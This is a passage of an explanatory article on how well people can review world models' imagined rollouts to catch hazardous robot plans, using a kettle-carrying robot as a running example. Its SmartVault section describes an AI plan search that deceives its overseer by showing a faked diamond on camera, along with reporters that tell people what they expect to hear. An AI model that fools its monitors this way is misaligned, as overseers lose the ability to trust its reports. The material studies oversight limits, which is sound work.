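# Visual inspection of world models' imagined rollouts to find hazardous plans

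## World models, imagined rollouts and the task of checking them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use world models to test actions without carrying them out. The model takes the present situation and a proposed action and predicts the next situation. It then predicts again from its own prediction, for as many steps as the designer has set. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout, and researchers often describe it as "imagined" because nothing in it has happened. If another network turns the predicted states into images, the rollout becomes a short video of something the agent could bring about.

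Such videos could be used as a safety check. Before a robot acts or is deployed, a person could look at its rollouts and stop any plan that ends in a collision, a spill or an injury. Meteorologists, engineers and satellite operators already use displays that let them review many simulated futures without going through them one at a time. Whether this approach works for a learned world model is an open question. No published study seems to have combined human reviewers, these displays and rollouts from a learned model, so the evidence has to come from related work. How well that evidence transfers depends a good deal on the kind of agent under review.

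The term "world model" is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that output both predictions and actions under this name. Checking plans requires a narrower type of model, one that takes a particular action as input and predicts its outcome. As Zhu notes, a video generator that continues a clip without taking an action as input averages over the behaviour in its training data. It can show what tends to happen in kitchens, but it cannot compare plans.

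### How a world model produces a rollout

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides a typical world model into four parts. An encoder, E, turns an observation such as a camera image into a latent state, a vector or grid of numbers that represents the situation. A history function, H, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, which matters when the camera's view is incomplete. The dynamics model, F, predicts the next latent state. The decoder, D, turns a latent state back into an image.

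The latent state is usually smaller than the image, though not always. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks. It reduces a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, to a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 numbers. The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) represents a frame as a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, which is more numbers than the image had. A person cannot interpret either grid by looking at it directly.

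With these parts, and with x for an image, z for a latent state, h for the history and a for an action, one rollout of a plan of T actions goes as follows:

```
z[0] = E(h[0], x[0])                 encode the current camera image
for t = 0 to T-1:
    h[t+1] = H(h[t], z[t], a[t])     add the plan's next action to the history
    z[t+1] = random draw from F(h[t+1])     predict the next latent state
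    x[t+1] = D(h[t+1], z[t+1])       optional: decode a picture
```

This closely follows Oh's version, except that Oh takes each action from the agent's policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) instead of from a planner's fixed list.

Only the top line uses input from the real world. Every line below it depends on earlier predictions, so Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence of real events. Because of the random draw, the same plan can produce two different futures if it is run twice. No later step uses the decoded picture, and deleting the last line would leave the latent states unchanged, which is why Oh treats the decoder as a design choice and not a requirement. The picture is often a by-product for the agent, but it may be all that a reviewer, the person who inspects rollouts to find hazards, has to work with. Hansen and Wang found that the encoder, dynamics model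 and decoder can each introduce a hallucination, a predicted state that looks plausible but could not follow from the real situation and action.

### What each kind of agent leaves a reviewer to inspect

Some agents plan while they act, comparing candidate plans, or sequences of actions they could take, at every decision. They often search with the cross-entropy method. They draw a batch of random plans, roll each one out, score the predicted end states, keep the best few, draw the next batch from plans similar to those, and repeat. The agent then executes the first action of the winning plan, takes a new camera image and starts again. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a recent planner that works this way. Its basic score is the average squared difference between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal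 image. This reduces a grid of more than 300,000 numbers to one, and the planner never needs to turn a predicted state into a picture.

The planner in *V-JEPA 2* works the same way on a larger scale. It draws 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, 8,000 in all, and takes 16 seconds to choose one action. It returns the mean of the last distribution, which may not match any candidate it scored. A reviewer who looked at all 8,000 rollouts might therefore still not see the plan that the robot executes.

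*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta's research lab that is easier for a person to review. It starts from a vision-language-action policy, a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to motor commands. The policy proposes five short action sequences, and a fixed library adds eight simple motions such as "move left" or "close the gripper". The world model rolls out each of the 13 candidates for ten steps, the decoder turns the results into images, and a separate network scores how far the images progress towards the instruction. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score. Each decision takes about 13 seconds. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 23.75% to 66.25%. Because the scoring network needs images, a person could look at the same 13 clips before the arm moves. The score measures progress on the task, so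 a clip in which the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the right object might still score quite well.

Other agents use imagined rollouts during training, not while acting. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, then improved the policy of their agent, Dreamer 4, by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. When it acts, its policy picks each action directly, so there are no candidate plans to compare and no rollout to inspect. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robotics example, World-VLA-Loop, which refines vision-language-action policies inside a world model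 that predicts future frames and a yes-or-no reward.

Hafner and colleagues decoded some of the training rollouts of such an agent for illustration, but training rollouts are a poor substitute for a plan. They start from situations in the recorded data rather than the robot's current situation, and earlier versions of the policy produced most of them. A reviewer would do better to ask for new rollouts, made by running the finished policy inside the world model from the current situation. These forecast what the policy might do, but the agent is not committed to following them.

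World-action models generate the predicted future and the action together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter robot model from NVIDIA. Each round of computation produces a stretch of video and the matching motor commands, covering 1.6 seconds on the two-armed robots. After the robot has moved, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, which stops errors from accumulating. A reviewer would see one video per stretch and no alternatives. The video does seem to be a reliable guide to the action. Ye and colleagues report that most failures began in the generated video and that the robot then carried out the mistakes it showed. If that holds for hazards too, a bad plan should be visible before the robot acts on it. But there would be very little time to review the video, because the designers aimed for a delay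 under about 200 milliseconds. Their fastest version achieves this by computing the action from a video that is still partly noise.

Many world-action models produce no video to inspect. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) groups them by how they use video prediction to choose actions. One design generates a full video and works out the actions from it, and another, DreamZero's, generates both at once. A third needs less computation and passes only internal features of the video network to the part that chooses actions. The tutorial warns that these features are harder to inspect and can make it unclear whether the policy uses any real information about the future. The design that needs the least computation predicts video only during training.

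Designers are more likely to keep the video if it helps the robot, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one model on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. The version that generated no future succeeded in 91.8% of trials, and the two that did generate one succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, so generating the future added computation without raising the success rate. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on tasks absent from training. It reports success rates of 9.2% without a generated future and 96.7% with one in simulation, and 13.3% and 80.0% on a physical robot. The most likely reason for the difference is that RoboTwin tests tasks the models had practised. However, *iWAM* also presents a model that recovers most of the benefit from a single pass through the video network without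 decoding any frames, which leaves no video for a person to inspect.

These types of agent overlap. According to *HWAM* (2026), NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has one mode that predicts the result of given actions and another that generates video and action jointly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) mentions τ₀, a model that offers both joint generation and a simulator for candidate actions. With such a system, a reviewer who dislikes the jointly generated future could ask for rollouts of other actions.

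### A kettle, a seated person and 1,280 rollouts

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a full kettle past a seated person. The robot plans while it acts, and it has a decoder. Its planner compares 64 candidate plans that differ in route, height and speed. Because the same plan can turn out in different ways, the planner runs 20 rollouts of each. Each rollout has 30 steps at 10 steps per second, so it covers three seconds of motion. One decision therefore produces 64 × 20 = 1,280 rollouts and 1,280 × 30 = 38,400 frames. Watching them all at normal speed would take 3,840 seconds, or 64 minutes.

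The robot is invented, but the quantities are plausible. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) draws 96 candidates in each of three rounds and looks five steps ahead at 10 steps per second. That makes 288 half-second futures, a little under two and a half minutes in total. The 8,000 one-step predictions in *V-JEPA 2* would fill about 33 minutes at that model's four frames per second if someone decoded them. DREAMSTEER's 13 short clips are at the low end of the range. The kettle robot's total is high mainly because it runs every plan 20 times.

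Replanning increases the amount of video to review per second of movement. If the robot carries out its chosen plan to the end, the reviewer has to watch 64 minutes of video for three seconds of movement. If it executes one step and plans again, the reviewer has to watch 64 minutes for a tenth of a second of movement, and the seated person will have left long before the review is over. Watching every rollout is therefore impractical, so a reviewer of the kettle robot needs a display that condenses the rollouts or a rule for picking a few of them, or else has to review rollouts of typical situations in advance.

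### Ensembles and the two sources of uncertainty

Condensing many simulated futures is an old problem in simulation science. Weather forecasters run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, because their measurements of today's atmosphere are imperfect, and then look at how far the results spread. Such a set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. Members can differ in starting point, in parameters, in the model itself or in random noise. (Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for several networks trained to do the same job.)

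A world model can produce an ensemble in all of these ways:

- Keep the plan fixed and change the random seed, so that the draws in the algorithm above come out differently. The kettle robot gets its 20 rollouts per plan like this.
- Train several world models separately and run the same plan through each.
- Vary the starting state, for example by shifting the estimated position of the person's knees a few centimetres.
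- Vary the actions, which is what the 64 candidate plans do.

Varying the actions differs from the other sources of variation because the robot chooses its actions. The 64 plans differ because the robot has yet to choose among them, while the 20 rollouts of one plan differ because the outcome of that plan is uncertain. If three of the 20 rollouts of one plan end in a spill, the model's estimate of that plan's spill risk is roughly 15%. If three of the 64 plans always end in a spill, the robot can choose one of the other 61. A display that pools all 1,280 rollouts makes these two cases hard to tell apart. *VJEPA* (2026) shows how a planner can use the spread within a plan. When the world model is stochastic, each plan has a distribution of latent trajectories, and the planner can score the plan by the average or by a criterion that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

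Uncertainty about a plan has two sources. One is chance in the environment. The seated person may or may not stretch out a leg in the next three seconds, and further training will not remove this uncertainty. The other is model uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. If the training recordings contained few full kettles, the model may be wrong about how the water moves, and more recordings would help.

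The distinction matters to a reviewer because the remedies differ. A plan that is risky by chance calls for a larger safety margin, while a plan that the model has not learned to predict calls for distrust of the video, including the rollouts in which all goes well. The two cases look alike on a screen. Hansen and Wang treat disagreement between random seeds as a sign of model uncertainty, and in their tests it rose and fell with the model's actual errors. But chance can also make seeds disagree, since a perfect model of a coin toss would still give heads under one seed and tails under another. Comparing separately trained models is a better way to tell the two cases apart. If every model predicts even odds, the coin is random; if one predicts heads with near certainty and another predicts tails, at least one of them has not learned how the coin behaves. This method also fails when all the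 models were trained on the same recordings and share the same gap, since they may then agree on something false.

### Counting hazards and misses

A hazard is an outcome the reviewer is supposed to prevent. For the kettle robot, hot water on the person certainly counts, and so does a collision with the chair. Whether a splash on the floor counts needs to be settled beforehand, because every figure about a reviewer's performance depends on it.

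Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a hazard. The miss rate is the share of hazards that a reviewer or automatic detector is shown but does not report. Both depend on whether an item is a rollout or a plan. Suppose one of the 64 plans spills water on the person in 12 of its 20 rollouts, and no other rollout contains a hazard. Prevalence is then 12 in 1,280 (0.9%) by rollout and 1 in 64 (1.6%) by plan. A reviewer who flags nine of the 12 hazardous rollouts has a miss rate of 25% by rollout but zero by plan, since a single flag is enough to rule the plan out.

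The miss rate covers only hazards that someone had a chance to see. If a plan would really spill one time in 20, and the world model has this risk exactly right, the chance that none of its 20 rollouts contains a spill is 0.95 to the power of 20, about 36%. In that case a flawless reviewer passes a plan with a 5% risk of scalding someone, and the miss rate stays at zero. Hazards that the model has never learned to predict are also left out of the miss rate, because they don't appear in the rollouts.

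Plain accuracy is misleading when hazards are rare. A detector that labeled all 1,280 kettle rollouts safe would be correct on about 99% of them but miss every spill. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of hazards detected and the percentage of safe rollouts labeled safe. The same detector would score 50%, the average of 0% and 100%, which is no better than flipping a coin for each rollout.

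## Arguments about what a displayed rollout can reveal

The case for inspecting rollouts rests on four premises:

1. The agent's choice of action depends on its predictions.
2. The predictions contain the hazard.
3. The display preserves the hazard.
4. The reviewer recognises the hazard in time to stop the plan.

A reviewer stops a hazard only if all four premises hold for it. Even if each premise held independently for nine hazards in ten, a reviewer would stop only about two-thirds of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The premises also fail for different reasons, so fixing one often does nothing for another.

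### Agents that act without using a rollout

Dreamer agents are the clearest exception to the idea that choices depend on predictions, because they use imagined rollouts only in training. The training objective in *Dream to Control* (2019) is to maximise the predicted reward. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a trained Dreamer policy still needs the world model to encode its observations. The policy no longer needs the model to generate imagined rollouts.

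Some agents search through imagined futures before they act but gain little from doing so. MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by searching with a learned model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off parts of its search across eight tasks. On a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for full MuZero, agents that searched during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3%. Search at decision time helped a good deal in Go on a small board and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a simulated two-link pendulum upright, but it added little in the other tasks.

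In world-action models, the predicted future affects the action, at least in unfamiliar conditions. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models that differed in whether the action network could use the predicted future. On familiar tasks, the two versions scored 97.75% and 96.85%. When the researchers changed things like the lighting and camera angle, the version with access to the predicted future scored 67.72% and the other scored 53.75%.

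The finished video hardly seems to matter, though. The video network starts from random noise and removes it over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues let the action network use only the first pass, when the future frames were still pure noise. Running the other nine passes, which produce a watchable video, added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four settings. *GlanceWAM* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the images matter, reporting a 7.8% gain on simulated kitchen tasks from using predicted images at test time.

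If the action depends on intermediate features that the network computes while generating the video, the action might not match the video. Ye and colleagues observed that DreamZero's failures usually began in its generated video, which suggests that the action and the video tend to agree, presumably because one network produces both. But *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) argues that researchers need to test this agreement directly. A plausible video and a successful task do not establish that the video shows what the action would cause.

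The best reply to these objections is that inspection doesn't strictly need the first premise, because a forecast can be useful even when it has no effect on what it predicts, as with the weather. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes how to forecast the behaviour of any policy, including one that never uses a world model. The policy receives a real image and chooses its actions, and the world model generates the images that would follow. The policy then chooses its next actions from the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

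In this forecast, a wrong image changes both the displayed outcome and the policy's next action, so after a few rounds the reviewer may be watching the policy respond to a situation that would never have arisen. There is no fixed plan to veto, but the reviewer can still decide whether to let this policy act in this kind of situation.

### Models that leave the hazard out

Some models are trained in ways that don't require them to predict hazards. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's model to predict only the reward at each step, the value (roughly, the total reward to come) and the choice of move. This training doesn't require the hidden state to match the true state of the environment, or to hold enough information to reconstruct an image of it.

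Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model is free to ignore. Their definition uses the Bellman update, the standard step for estimating how good a situation is:

```
T[v](s) = average of  r(s, a) + γ · v(s')
```

Here s is the current situation, a is the action the policy takes, r is the expected reward, s' is the next situation, v gives each situation a value, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies and value functions if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

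Suppose the kettle robot's score depends only on delivery, so that v is 1 whenever the kettle has arrived, even if the seated person is scalded. In reality, a fast route always delivers the kettle but scalds the person 2% of the time. The model assigns a scald a probability of zero. The average value of what follows is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1 in reality and 1 × 1 = 1 in the model. Because the updates match, training on reward and value would never correct the mistake, and a decoder attached to this model would not show a scald because the model never predicts one.

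One reply within the same theory is to add a function for the scald to those the model must get right. Let h equal 1 if the person has a scald and 0 otherwise. The average of h is 0.02 in reality and 0 in the model, so a model that must match this average cannot leave out the scald. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding functions or policies can only narrow the set of acceptable models, and that with enough of them only a perfect model is left, provided the designer's class of models contains one.

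They also bound how fast the set narrows as functions are added. With S situations, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of acceptable transition tables has at most S × (S × A − m × k) dimensions. In a toy world with four situations, two actions and two policies, this limit falls from 24 with one function to 16 with two, 8 with three and 0 with four. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of the existing ones does not narrow the set.

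This works for hazards that someone has thought of, but a designer who can write down h can also program an alarm that goes off whenever the predicted h is high, and then nobody needs to watch the rollouts. Human reviewers are most useful for hazards nobody listed, which a model trained only on listed quantities is most likely to leave out.

A broader remedy is to make the model predict images as well. When Hamrick and colleagues tried this with MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent behaved in much the same way, so the extra requirement seems to reduce performance very little, if at all. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) likewise describes a decoder trained alongside MuZero to make its hidden states readable. Some evidence suggests that training without reward also helps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared models of a simulated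 running robot. Models trained on video alone had about 46% as much error as a task-trained model in predicting how task-related quantities would change, though the comparison covered only two families of model.

Image prediction is also limited to what a camera can see. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With a world model trained on colour images, the safety controller failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials. With infrared images added, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

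In their other experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A spill is easy to see once it happens, but a camera image cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the model trained on colour images predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. A model that also had touch data made this mistake once.

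The kettle robot would probably have both problems, since a kettle looks much the same full or empty, hot or cold. Kim and colleagues measured the predictions with an automatic classifier rather than human viewers, but no viewer can recover information that the predictions lack. For the wax, they supplied infrared data during training only. For the rice, they adjusted how readily the controller intervened, based on the model's record of predicting failures. Both changes made the robot safer and more cautious when it had only a colour camera.

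### Decoders that omit or invent details

Even if the latent states contain the hazard, the displayed rollout may not show it. The planner uses those states directly, and a separately trained decoder only turns them into images for the reviewer. Decoder errors don't affect the robot's performance, so ordinary testing of the robot won't expose them.

A decoder can leave small details out of an image. Designers commonly train decoders to keep the average difference between the decoded image and the real one small. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a stream of water 3 pixels wide and 40 pixels long covers 120 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.24%, so a decoder that paints the background over the stream scores almost as well as one that draws it. A decoder can also add details that the latent state leaves unspecified. It has to draw something there, and it will tend to draw whatever was usual in its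 training images, such as a dry lap for a seated person.

The dynamics model can also give the decoder a wrong state. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) studied a world model whose decoder they used only for inspection. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination: predicted states that no action could produce from the present situation, such as a wall dissolving, and states that a different action would have produced.

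A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a wall that dissolves, because common sense rules it out. A plausible outcome that the action wouldn't actually produce is much harder to catch. If the video shows the kettle passing well clear of the person's knees, nothing looks odd, and the reviewer could catch the error only by knowing that these motor commands send the kettle lower. Alrasheed and colleagues call such errors silent because nothing reveals them until the real outcome occurs.

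One answer is to make the robot's decisions depend on the decoded images. The scoring network in DREAMSTEER works on these images, so a decoder that drops or invents objects would lower the robot's success rate, and its designers would have a reason to fix it. They would have less reason to fix errors that affect only safety.

Developers can also test the decoder separately by encoding real photographs of spills, decoding the result and checking whether the water is still there. If the water is missing, the display cannot be trusted to show spills. A successful test is only partial evidence that the display is reliable, because the latent states at the end of a long rollout may differ from any that a real photograph would produce.

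### The SmartVault: an accurate picture of the wrong thing

A hazard can get through a faithful display and still go unrecognised. The best-known version of this argument comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with an array of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system operates it instead, in four steps:

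1. A learned predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People look at predicted images and judge whether the outcome is good.
3. A second model learns to imitate those judgements.
4. A search goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted images the second model rates highly.

Searching for action sequences with good predicted outcomes is close to inspecting imagined rollouts, except that the reviewer's judgement is automated so that it can cover more plans. Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but people can judge many others only by the predicted picture. If the task is to protect a diamond, the search might therefore settle on a sequence that leaves a fake on the pedestal, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real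 one.

The prediction in this case is correct, because the camera will show a diamond. There is no hallucination to detect, and a more accurate world model would make no difference. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it had to compute what would happen in the room to predict the image, but the image doesn't show the theft.

Christiano and colleagues accept that installing more cameras is a sensible response, but they do not want to rely on it. Sufficiently complex plans might defeat any fixed set of sensors, and they consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful search can find ways round them. They would prefer to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions about the predictor's internal state, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

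Training the reporter is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One translates the predictor's internal state into plain language. The other works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the owner needs the truth. Any mistakes in the human answers would favour the reporter that imitates people.

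Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a fix, proposed by outside researchers in a prize competition, that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The rationale is that a reporter with access to the internal state has more information to report. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories that fit the video.

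A later proposal, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, drops the questions. It looks for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in cases where the diamond really stayed in place. For a new plan, it checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped in a fake, the predicted image is the same, but that explanation no longer applies. The proposal needs a precise definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations inside a large network, and it leaves both as open problems.

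Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault a simplified caricature, and they worry about future systems whose plans people cannot follow. People can follow a kitchen robot's three-second plan for moving a kettle, but a milder version of the problem can arise even with a simple planner. Suppose the score penalises every spill that appears in the predicted image, and on some routes the robot's own arm hides the person's lap. A spill behind the arm goes unpenalised, so the planner will rate those routes as highly as routes without a spill. A second camera on the other side of the room would deal with this quite well, so the "more cameras" reply is a good deal stronger for ordinary robots than for the SmartVault.

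A reviewer also has to recognize a hazardous plan before the robot moves. Reviewing rollouts of typical situations in advance removes the time pressure, but only for situations someone thought to include.

### Why a planner selects for optimistic errors

A world model that is rarely wrong can still be wrong about most of the plans an agent carries out. A plan's predicted score is its true score plus an error, and the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score. A plan's high rank therefore depends partly on its true score and partly on an error in its favour.

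If all 64 kettle plans are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. With 8,000 plans, it will be too high by about 3.8. Searching more plans therefore makes the winning prediction less trustworthy, unless the model also improves.

The problem is worse when the dangerous plans would otherwise score well. Suppose 32 of the 64 plans take a short route that spills water on the person, and the other 32 take a longer, safe route. The model correctly predicts the spill for 30 of the short routes and misses it for two, so it is wrong about 3% of the 64 plans. But if the score rewards speed and penalises predicted spills, those two plans score highest and the planner picks one of them. A reviewer who checks only the chosen plan's rollout sees a quick delivery with no spill.

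Hamrick and colleagues saw something similar in MuZero. Its usual search favours moves to which the policy assigns high probability. When they replaced it with a search that tries every move, performance fell sharply. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which has five available moves, five steps of this search were enough to try each move once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. This performed much worse than the policy with no search. It did so even when the game's exact simulator replaced the learned model, so errors in the value estimates were enough to cause the drop. Hamrick and colleagues think these errors tend to be larger for unlikely moves, which a wide search tries more often.

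More search can be harmless. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move in Go. When they gave it up to 10 seconds, it still matched a program that searched with the exact rules. In Atari games, the gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move. The effect of more search depends on whether the model stays accurate in the situations the search reaches.

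This suggests some precautions. The designer can restrict the search to actions that resemble the training data, as DREAMSTEER largely does by taking candidates from a trained policy and a short list of simple motions. The reviewer can ask to see rejected plans that closely resemble the chosen one. If 30 similar routes end in a spill and two do not, the predictions for those two are suspect. Developers can also run the chosen plan through a second, separately trained model. Its errors did not affect which plan was chosen, so they are no more likely to make the plan look better than worse. This works less well if both models learned from the same recordings.

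### How many rollouts a reviewer would need

Even a world model that has a risk exactly right may not show it in a small batch of rollouts, and rarer hazards need much larger batches. If a kettle plan causes a scald in 2% of its rollouts, and each rollout is an independent draw, the probability that 20 rollouts show at least one is

```
1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33
```

If a plan scalds someone one time in 50, a reviewer who watches 20 rollouts will see no scald about two times out of three. The reviewer would need to watch 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

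This assumes that the reviewer notices every scald. If the reviewer notices 70% of them, the chance of catching one in any given rollout falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4%. In general, with p the share of rollouts that contain the hazard and d the share of hazards that the reviewer notices, the number needed for 95% is

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·d)
```

rounded up, which gives 213. The 70% is only an illustration, and measured miss rates vary a lot with the task.

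| Rollouts of one plan | Viewing time at 3 seconds each | Chance that at least one shows a scald | Chance that the reviewer notices at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute | 33% | 25% |
| 149 | 7.5 minutes | 95% | 88% |
| 213 | 10.7 minutes | 99% | 95% |

Watching 213 rollouts of each of the 64 plans would take more than 11 hours. The method is impractical for rarer hazards, since detecting a scald rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 rollouts of a single plan, even with a reviewer who misses nothing.

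By the same calculation, a reviewer who sees no scald in 20 rollouts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only scald rates above about 14%. That assurance is far too weak for a robot carrying boiling water past someone's knees.

The assumption of independence also matters for human reviewers. Watching more clips will make up for missing 30% of scalds at random, but not for missing every scald that happens behind the robot's arm.

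The most serious problem is that p in these formulas is the rate of scalds in the model's rollouts, which can differ from the real rate. If the real rate is 2% but the model generates a scald only once in 1,000 rollouts, then 149 rollouts have about a 14% chance of showing one, rather than the 95% chance they would have if the two rates matched. If the model never generates a scald, the chance is zero however many rollouts the reviewer watches. Changing the random seed does not correct the model's rate, because every rollout still comes from the same network with the same gaps in its training.

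A reviewer who is unsure about the model can include that doubt in the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the model cannot produce scalds at all and a 90% chance that it produces them at the correct 2% rate, the probability of seeing at least one scald in 149 rollouts is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. No number of rollouts can raise this probability above 90%, so past a certain point the reviewer would do better to test the model than to watch more rollouts.

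Robot world models seem prone to repeated errors of this kind. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, describes a "success prior", a tendency to generate plausible successes without following the actions precisely. Standard measures of video quality cannot distinguish such a model from one that follows its actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites the benchmark as showing that believable predictions may not reflect disturbances that should cause failure. A kettle model with a success prior would show the water being delivered safely in rollout after rollout.

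Comparing separately trained models can expose some of these errors. But Vakalis found that disagreement between models ranked their errors well only near the training data, and a reviewer most needs the warning in unfamiliar situations. A more direct check is to carry out the same actions from the same starting point outside the world model and compare the results. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* does this with a conventional simulator, which replays the commands and records where the robot's hand goes.

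## Measurements of rollout accuracy and of automatic error signals

A rollout can show a reviewer a hazard only if the latent state holds the relevant facts and the model carries them forward correctly. Researchers have measured both, mostly in video games and robot simulations, and recently on real robot arms. They have also built automatic signals that estimate how wrong a prediction is before anyone knows the real outcome.

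### What researchers can read out of latent states

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a known quantity, such as the position of a ball, from a network's internal numbers. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect readings, 0 for readings no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

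In Breakout, simple linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but its vertical position with an R² of only 0.58 and 0.57. They recovered the score and the paddle's position almost perfectly, but this is little evidence about the world models because a probe on the raw pixels did just as well. In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the picture, the probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 and 0.98. The position of a small moving object in a busy scene was therefore the hardest quantity to recover, and a stream of water from a kettle is more like the ball than the paddle in this respect.

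Zhang also shifted the internal state of IRIS along the directions the probes had found. Bigger shifts produced bigger changes in the model's predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.96, so the model seems to use this information. But the probes read states that came from real frames, so they show what information the model has at the start of a rollout. Much of it could be lost 20 predicted steps later.

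*Demystifying MuZero Planning* trained MuZero with a decoder that turns its predicted states into images, using Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, then compared decoded and real images after up to 20 predicted steps. The board positions stayed accurate for several steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout the decoder failed to draw the ball even without any prediction. MuZero's training rolled the model forward only five steps at a time, and the Atari images got much worse beyond five steps.

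MuZero still played well. Its search averages the estimated value of many imagined positions, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A reviewer looking at one decoded frame doesn't benefit from this averaging. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when the decoder's error had a training weight of 15 or less, and much better at 25 or more, but the game scores showed no trend. An agent's good performance is therefore poor evidence that its decoded images are right.

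A reviewer could treat blur as a warning. In a Gomoku search tree, legal positions decoded sharply, while impossible ones, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point, came out blurry. Modern video generators mostly lack this cue, because their wrong predictions look as sharp as their right ones.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) projects MuZero's latent states into three dimensions and colours them by predicted value. States with similar values end up close together, which would help a reviewer find hazardous plans only if the hazard affected the agent's score.

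Accuracy also depends on whose behaviour the model has to predict. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for a policy with the rewards that policy earned. The errors grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by keeping mostly to likely moves, but a reviewer who asks what would happen if the robot did something quite different does not avoid it.

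### Rollouts compared with what really happened

A model can represent the present correctly and still be wrong about what an action will change. Vakalis tested for this in three steps:

1. Train a probe to read a quantity, such as the forward speed of a simulated running robot, and check that it works on new frames.
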